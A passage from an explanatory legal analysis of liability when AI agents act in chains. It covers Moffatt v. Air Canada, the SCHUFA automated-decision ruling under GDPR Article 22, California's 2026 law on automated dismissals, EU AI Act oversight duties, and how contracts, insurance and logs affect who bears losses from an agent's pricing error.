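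Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

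The case is a weak precedent, though it is often cited as proof that companies are legally responsible for their AI. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided it, and other courts don't have to follow the decision. The airline, represented by an employee, didn't submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The legal ground also limits the precedent. It was negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it, and the tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its relationship with a consumer. A court might expect more checking from a company with its own purchasing department.

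Still, Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If a court takes the same view of the bracket order, the supplier can't escape responsibility for the quotation by blaming its agent, and neither can the manufacturer for the acceptance.

### What can the excluded trader claim?

The trader's best argument comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article can protect her because a sole trader is a natural person, but it wouldn't protect a limited company in the same position.

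The manufacturer and the scoring company could each deny having made such a decision, the manufacturer because it knew only her score and the scoring company because it only supplied a number. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

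The court went through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. **Software alone must make it.** SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically from personal data.
3. **It must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.** The German court had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, a low score leads the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

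SCHUFA's score could therefore itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU was concerned that people would otherwise lose their protection when several companies are involved. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, because it would have made no decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it, because banks generally don't know how the agency calculated it. The ruling binds other national courts in the EU that face a similar issue, according to the CJEU's press release.

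Chains of agents split decisions in this way. The manufacturer's agent has the trader's score of 41 and the cut-off of 50. The scoring company knows about the debt but not which orders she has lost because of it. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the trader may be able to demand an explanation from the scoring company, which can give one. Even if a buyer at the manufacturer approved the final choice of supplier, that wouldn't necessarily help the scoring company, because the trader had been eliminated before the buyer saw the list.

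The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. If the manufacturer's records show that its agent dropped 196 of the last 200 suppliers with low scores, the case looks much like SCHUFA's. If half of the low-scoring suppliers still received a request for a quotation, the scoring company could argue that its score was only one factor. The judgment also concerned one score and one kind of user, so it's less clear what happens if the score first goes to a supplier-vetting service, whose agent turns it into a rating of "unsuitable" and passes that rating to the manufacturer's agent.

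She would probably have most trouble showing that the effect on her was significant enough. The SCHUFA case was about credit, and the GDPR's other example is automated recruitment. A court may not consider the loss of one €2,200 order similarly serious, but it might if most of her potential customers used the same score.

If she meets all three conditions, the automated decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract between her and the company responsible for the data, authorised by national or EU law, or based on her explicit consent. The contract exception looks like a poor fit for the scoring company, which has no contract with her. Even where an exception applies, she must get safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include the right to have a person look at the case, to give her view and to contest the result. She can also ask for meaningful information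 about the logic behind the score.

Article 22 doesn't oblige the manufacturer to buy from her. To get compensation, she would have to show that the unlawful decision caused her a loss, so she would need evidence that the manufacturer would otherwise have chosen her €2.20 brackets. Her loss would be the profit on the order, not the full €2,200.

### California's rule on dismissals

California passed a narrower law in September 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The definition covers systems that issue a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, so it would normally include an agent that recommends a dismissal.

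An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the system's data or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system, and name a person to contact.

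The rule on proof is unusually helpful to employees. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This clause uses "deactivation" where the rest of the statute uses "termination", which may lead to legal disputes. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over it.

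Andon Labs' staff reviewed their shop agent's recommendation before dismissing the late employee, so the new law might have required little more than a record of the evidence and a notice. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and enforcement actions can also seek punitive damages. The law wouldn't help a supplier like the sole trader, because it protects only employees. A broader bill with the same nickname, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered independent contractors and hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

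### Duties to supervise under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and supervise certain AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, most of which appear in a list called Annex III. The list includes systems for hiring and managing workers and for assessing individual people's creditworthiness, but not systems for negotiating the price of steel brackets. In the example, the Act's oversight duties would therefore apply to the agent that scored the trader but not to the agent that agreed to pay €24,000.

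The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the companies that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system works. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that they are subject to it. The trader would then at least learn that the system exists.

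Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. The manufacturer does not control the scoring company's logs, so this duty does not require it to keep them. If the trader learns of her exclusion after eight months, the scoring company may already have deleted its logs.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with its Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery. The GDPR already applies, so the trader doesn't have to wait to use Article 22.

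Singapore has chosen guidance over legislation. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which recommends that companies limit an agent's powers before they deploy it, make people accountable for it, add technical controls and inform users. Although compliance is voluntary, a court could treat such a document as evidence of what a careful company would have done, which might matter to a manufacturer that gave its agent no price limit.

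### Do chains leave losses that nobody answers for?

Lawyers who think existing law is enough argue that every agent has a user who answers for what it does. In their view, the manufacturer and the supplier can settle the price under contract law, and whichever loses can then sue its own software vendor. Article 10 of the Model Law supports this view, since under it a company can't excuse a breach of the law merely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL also made Article 8, a special rule on unexpected actions, optional because it found that many countries didn't need one.

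The opposing argument is that fault is hard to prove. Suppose a court makes the manufacturer pay the €24,000, and the manufacturer tries to recover the extra €21,600 from someone else. The supplier's price list had no separate field for the unit. The supplier's software vendor built an agent that dropped the words "box of ten". The manufacturer's vendor built an agent that didn't flag a tenfold increase. Each company can argue that the order would have been correct if one of the others had done its job.

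In an ordinary civil claim like Moffatt's, the claimant has to show that the facts are more likely than not as claimed. If the manufacturer needs to prove which company caused the error and the evidence makes all three equally likely, then for each of them

P(this company caused the error) = 1/3 < 1/2

and the manufacturer loses all three claims, even if one of the companies must have caused the error. Some legal systems relax this rule when several parties may have caused the same damage. But the manufacturer could still fail if each agent worked exactly as its vendor had promised and the loss came only from the combination.

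A company whose agents overpay can't recover the money under EU product liability law. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have eased the burden of proof in some claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

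UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that AI can make existing law harder to apply because people may be unable to explain an output or trace its source. The Model Law also leaves claims against software vendors to other law, so it helps with disputes between the manufacturer and the supplier but not with their disputes against the companies behind their agents.

"Liability gap" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the manufacturer still bears the €21,600. It chose to use an agent, could have set a limit and can negotiate with its vendor. That may be a reasonable result between businesses, but it is much harder to defend for the trader, who chose none of the software and can't see how it works. California's rule, which puts the burden of proof on the company that has the records, would be one way to help someone in her position.

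### How contracts, insurance and logs change the result

**Contracts can settle many of these questions in advance.** The manufacturer and the supplier could agree that either may cancel within two working days if a price differs from the last order's by more than 20%. They then wouldn't have to argue about what the supplier's agent knew. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard clauses for such agreements for the European Law Institute, in the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The institute hadn't approved the May version.

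The contract with the software vendor matters just as much. If the vendor promises that the agent will never accept a price more than 20% above the last one, the manufacturer only has to show that the agent accepted one, not why. But vendors often limit what they will pay. With a monthly fee of €200 and a cap of one year's fees, the manufacturer would recover at most €2,400 of its €21,600. The trader has no rights under any contract between these companies unless they choose to include her.

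**An insurer can pay a claim before anyone has found the cause of the loss.** The insured company doesn't have to wait, although the insurer may face the same difficulty proving the cause if it tries to recover the money from a vendor. Insurance works best when losses are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a large loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use the same agent and its errors affect all of them at once, the average is still ten claims a year, but with none in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. An insurer would have to charge more for that risk, exclude it or limit how many customers use the same model.

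**Proving what happened depends on the logs.** To recover its money, the manufacturer needs the quotation exactly as it arrived, the version of each agent, the limits in force and the tool calls that led to the acceptance. If the supplier's records show that "box of ten" was in the price list but missing from the agent's message, that may rule out two of the three equally likely causes. The manufacturer can't get those records just by asking, so the purchase agreement should require both sides to keep them and hand them over in a dispute. Keeping them for six months is probably not enough, since an auditor may not find an overpayment until the end of the financial year.

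The same logs can hurt the company that keeps them. A record of 196 exclusions out of 200 would help the trader show that the manufacturer's agent relied strongly on her score. A company might therefore prefer to store less, particularly where the law doesn't yet require it to keep anything.
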